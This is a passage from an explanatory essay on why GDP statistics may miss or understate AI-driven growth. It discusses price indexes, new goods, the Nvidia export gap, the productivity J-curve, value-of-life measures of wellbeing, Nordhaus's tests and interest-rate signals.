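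Korinek and McKelvey argue that GDP can measure the present accurately without indicating what is coming. Each new AI model now competes mainly with older models, so prices collapse. If AI becomes a close substitute for workers, buyers will compare its price with wages instead. The price might then fall more slowly, and growth in AI capacity that had been invisible in GDP could suddenly show up there. A finance ministry that plans ten years ahead from GDP data alone would miss the threat to its income-tax revenue.

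Their own figures differ from the shrinking-share example. They estimate that the AI sector's contribution to the economy, at current prices, grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025, raising its share of American GDP from about 0.15 to 0.8 per cent. Total spending multiplied even though the price of a given quality of output fell steeply. Taken at face value, this suggests an elasticity above one. But many of the buyers were using AI for the first time, and nearly half the total comes from training new models, which companies pay for in the hope of future sales. The share could still fall once most firms have adopted the technology.

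The 2,000 per cent figure is also open to question. It rests mainly on the price of AI models that reach a given score on standard tests. The price per unit of text fell by about 97 per cent a year, but answers became 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of an answer fell by 94 per cent. If a cheap model that matches an older one on a test is less useful at work, the true gain is smaller. The figure also depends on the averaging method. Korinek and McKelvey average the growth rates of AI use (about 3,800 per cent) and training (about 780 per cent). A Fisher index with the same equal shares gives roughly 1,750 per cent.

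National accounts count most AI as an intermediate input. If a law firm pays for AI to draft contracts, GDP includes the contracts, and the AI counts only as part of their cost. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains in AI had passed straight into final products, GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025. They treat these figures as upper bounds and do not claim that GDP is currently mismeasured by enough to matter for the headline figures.

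### New goods that lower measured growth

Real tastes are not homothetic. A starving person spends most of any extra money on food, while a billionaire does not. Trammell shows that when tastes are not homothetic, real GDP can move in the opposite direction from wellbeing.

In his example, an economy produces only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1 per cent a year. People are better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well. But GDP growth is now an average of 5 and 1 per cent. As people become full, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 per cent. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would fall and end up lower than if nobody had invented them, although people would have the same amount of food.

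Trammell also gives an example of explosive growth in a single product. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, so output of that book has in effect become infinite. GDP did not explode, because readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. In his model, output of every product explodes like this at its own date, but by then the product's share of spending has fallen to zero, and GDP grows at a constant rate throughout.

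AI could have this effect if it speeds up the invention of new products more than it speeds up the production of existing ones. Trammell doesn't think it must. If robots could make everything, including more robots, his central guess is that growth would eventually become about a million times faster than today. Some octopuses multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he sees no reason why machines should be slower. But he gives a one-in-three chance that something in fixed supply, such as beaches or human company, holds GDP growth below ten times its present rate. He adds a one-in-four chance of the same result if that doesn't happen. Together these make

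1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2

so his median forecast is that growth peaks at ten times today's rate. The inputs are guesses, as he says himself.

The argument is much stronger over long periods than short ones. Over a decade, most spending goes on things people were already buying at the start, and people are nearly always better off in countries or years with higher GDP. Even if the argument is right, a forecast of tenfold GDP growth that doesn't come true is still wrong. The argument implies that the forecaster should have used a different measure, and they would need to say in advance which one should show the acceleration.

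### Quality, new products and free services

Published GDP would leave things out even if everyone had the same homothetic tastes. An omission hides an acceleration only if the omission grows. If statisticians miss half a percentage point of growth every year, measured growth is always too low, but it still rises when true growth does.

The oldest of these problems is measuring changes in quality. In the 1990s the Yale economist William Nordhaus traced the price of light itself, from oil lamps to fluorescent bulbs, rather than the price of lamps and fuel that conventional indexes followed. He found that the conventional indexes had overstated the rise in price since 1800 by a factor of about a thousand, or roughly 3.6 per cent a year. An index that overstates price rises understates growth in output by the same amount.

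New products cause a related error. When a product disappears from the shops, statisticians usually assume that its price would have moved like the prices of the products that remain. But products often disappear because a competitor has replaced them with something better or cheaper, and the assumption misses that improvement. Philippe Aghion, Peter Klenow and colleagues estimated that this error led official figures to understate American growth by around half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013.

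AI could make both errors larger. Korinek and McKelvey report that statistical agencies regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 per cent a year as outliers, even in fast-moving technologies. But earlier claims that official statistics miss the gains from new technology have mostly proved too strong. Two studies they cite found that the statistics did miss some benefits from the internet and digital services, but too few to explain the slowdown in productivity over the past two decades. Korinek and McKelvey reply that the possible gain from those technologies was limited because they helped people work, whereas AI may replace the workers.

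Free services have no price, so they have no weight in GDP growth. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have proposed a measure called GDP-B, which adds the benefits of free services to GDP. They estimate these benefits by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service for a time. Including Facebook alone would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. Including a free chatbot could make a bigger difference, particularly if it replaces something people used to buy. When someone gets legal advice from a chatbot instead of paying $500 for a consultation, GDP is $500 lower until they spend the money on something else.

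Trammell points out that such surveys could in principle solve the problem of new goods completely, but only if tastes are homothetic. In practice, people also find it hard to put a price on losing something they have never paid for. Hulten and Nakamura, who work on extending the accounts to include home production, conclude that GDP shows the size of the economy, while wider measures of wellbeing show how far people's lives have improved.

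### Research and chip designs

National accounts count research as investment and value it at cost. If AI cuts the cost of a discovery from $10 million to $1 million, recorded investment falls by $9 million, although the discovery is just as good. The benefit appears in GDP only later, if firms use the discovery to produce more. A burst of automated research might therefore look like a decline at first.

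American GDP also misses most of the income from one kind of research. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) explains the gap with an invented example. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make a chip and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. The server maker puts the chip in a server and sells the server to an American data centre for $50,000.

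| | Correct record | Actual record |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | 0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Total added to US GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

The chip never enters the United States, so customs officers record no export. Epoch AI estimates that the missing exports lowered measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year. Measured growth in the latest quarter was only 1.5 per cent. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at the same pace, the error could reach nearly 2 points a year by the end of 2028, though few companies sustain such growth for long.

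Goldman Sachs had earlier estimated, as Fortune (2025) reported, that AI had added $160 billion to true American GDP since 2022 and that official figures missed most of it. The bank attributed the gap to the rule that components count only when someone buys the finished product. Epoch AI's explanation fits data centres better, since the accounts do count the servers in them as a final purchase and then subtract them as imports.

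This gap is well documented, and the BEA has confirmed how it arises. It grows with the AI boom, so it hides some acceleration. But it concerns profits from selling chips, and would exist even if the chips never made any other firm more productive.

### The productivity J-curve

New technology often requires firms to retrain staff and reorganise their work. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that this makes measured productivity dip before it rises, in the shape of a J.

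Measured productivity grows too slowly while firms are reorganising around AI, and too fast once the reorganisation raises output. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million a year. Five of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI, and recorded output falls to $9.5 million. The redesign is an investment, but accountants don't record it as one, so the firm looks 5 per cent less productive. A few years later the same workers produce $11 million. Measured productivity has risen 16 per cent from its low point, although the real improvement is 10 per cent.

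The effect was large for earlier technology. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors calculated that counting the unrecorded investment linked to computer hardware and software would have made American TFP 15.9 per cent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017.

The J-curve could explain why nine in ten executives report no effect from AI so far, but they would report the same if AI were never going to have much effect. Heavy spending by firms on reorganisation now, followed by a rise in productivity within a stated number of years, would favour the J-curve explanation. The executives' light use of AI doesn't suggest that most firms have begun reorganising.

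### Measuring progress by the value of life

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure wellbeing without adding up products. They start from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the pay people give up for safety. If workers accept $1,370 less a year for a job whose risk of death is lower by 1 in 10,000, they value a statistical life at $13.7 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

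This value depends on how good people expect the rest of their lives to be, and on how much they would enjoy an extra dollar. The argument has three steps:

1. The value of a statistical life equals the wellbeing someone expects over the rest of their life, divided by the wellbeing they would get from one more dollar. Lifetime wellbeing is therefore the value of life multiplied by the wellbeing from a dollar.
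2. Nobody can observe the wellbeing from a dollar, but interest rates show how fast people expect it to fall. Someone who values next year's wellbeing 1 per cent less than this year's, and who is content to save at 4.7 per cent interest, must expect a dollar to bring 3.7 per cent less wellbeing next year.
3. Putting these together,

growth of lifetime wellbeing = growth of the value of life + discount rate − interest rate

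The formula uses no price index, so it avoids the problems with new goods and quality. Anything that makes life more worth living, including cleaner air or more freedom, should raise the value people place on staying alive.

Trammell and Jones apply the formula to the United States:

| Period | Growth of the value of life (% a year) | Interest rate (%) | Growth of lifetime wellbeing (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
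| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3 per cent a year makes lifetime wellbeing about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. If the value of life instead rose in proportion to income, wellbeing would be about five times as high. Under the usual method, which assumes a fixed relation between consumption and wellbeing, it roughly doubles. That method also implies that even explosive growth in consumption would add little to wellbeing, because people run out of things they want. Trammell and Jones suggest that new goods keep raising the limit on how much wellbeing consumption can provide.

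Their result is very sensitive to the interest rate. An error of one percentage point, compounded over 84 years, changes the answer by a factor of 2.3. They use the return on short-term government bonds plus one point, because investors accept a low return on bonds that are easy to sell. If the right rate is four points above the bond return, wellbeing has fallen by more than half since 1940. In the table, all the gains come before 1980, followed by a slow decline. A change in data source may explain this pattern, since the estimates up to 1980 come from one study of young men's wages and the 2024 figure comes from a government department.

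In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell lists other explanations for the rapid rise. People may fear death more for reasons unrelated to the quality of life, such as declining belief in heaven. They may see dangerous jobs as riskier than they used to. Or a dollar may have lost its usefulness faster than savers expected. He thinks each explains part of the result.

The method would also be poor at detecting an acceleration as it happened. Explosive growth should raise interest rates, which lowers the right-hand side of the formula. If interest rates reached 31 per cent, the value of life would have to rise by more than 30 per cent a year for the formula to show any gain. Economists currently estimate that value at long intervals and disagree about its trend.

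Jones has used the value of life in two other ways that affect how to read GDP. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, counts additional people as a benefit as well as higher consumption per person. It estimates that, averaged across countries since 1960, 1 per cent more people has counted for nearly as much as 3 per cent more consumption per person. In *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), the value of life may rise faster than consumption, so a society may choose safety over faster growth as it gets richer, and slow growth after AI could partly reflect that choice.

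### Nordhaus's tests

Some economic changes should come with or before an acceleration in GDP, so one can look for those too. In a 2021 paper, Nordhaus set out seven such tests, based on the models in which machines gradually replace workers. If an economy is heading for a singularity, productivity and wages should grow faster and faster, capital should receive a rising share of income, and computers and software should make up a rising share of capital. Another test is whether buyers shift their spending towards the products whose prices fall fastest, as in the elasticity-of-two case above.

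Two of the seven tests were positive, those for capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. The other five, including the one for faster productivity growth, were negative. Nordhaus calculated that even the two positive trends would take on the order of a century to reach the levels that a singularity requires.

His data end before ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti's figures show that capital's share has risen further since 2000, but they also show information technology earning a shrinking share of business income. The AI spending that Korinek and McKelvey measure gives more support to the prediction of an explosion, because its share of GDP rose about fivefold in two years, but it is still too small to change the result for the whole economy.

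These tests use current data, so they could miss a change that is only a few years old. They are more useful for ruling out that an economy-wide explosion has already begun than for predicting whether one will.

### What interest rates imply

Financial markets look ahead. In January 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation, should already be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more. In the standard model

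real interest rate = discount rate + η × growth of consumption

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people become richer. With a discount rate of 1 per cent and η equal to 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent.

The same conclusion follows from the return on capital. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines do all the work and each machine can build half a machine a year. Nobody would lend at 5 per cent if they could earn 50 per cent by buying machines, so the interest rate has to rise to the return on machines.

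Chow and his coauthors add that fear of AI should raise rates too, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save for old age. Low rates are therefore evidence against both hopeful and catastrophic forecasts. Because long-term real rates in the United States were then below 2 per cent, they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within about thirty years.

Investors have a large incentive to correct a mistaken market. A bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs $55 at an interest rate of 2 per cent and less than $6 at 10 per cent. Investors who foresaw such a rise in rates could sell these bonds short and keep most of the difference. But they might have to hold the position for years before others agreed, and many would run out of money or patience first. Investors may also be wrong about AI, in which case interest rates would reflect little more than their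 opinion.

The simple formula also has a poor record. American consumption per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1940, so with the values above, the formula implies that real rates should have averaged about 3 per cent. In Trammell and Jones's data, they averaged 0.9 per cent, and −3.9 per cent in the fast-growing 1940s. One likely reason is that people also save in case of disaster. AI could strengthen that motive, since workers who fear losing their jobs may save more even if they expect the economy to boom.

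New goods further weaken the link between growth and interest rates. Interest rates depend on how quickly people expect an extra dollar to become less useful to them as they get richer. If AI brings treatments and products that nobody can buy today, an extra dollar may remain very useful even to rich people, and they will still want to save at modest interest rates. This argument applies only to savers. If machines earned 50 per cent a year, firms would borrow to buy more of them until interest rates rose or the return on machines fell.

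A rise in interest rates would not prove that people expect faster growth either. Korinek and McKelvey expect building data centres to push up rates by itself, because it competes with other uses for electricity, skilled labour and money. Heavier government borrowing would also raise them.
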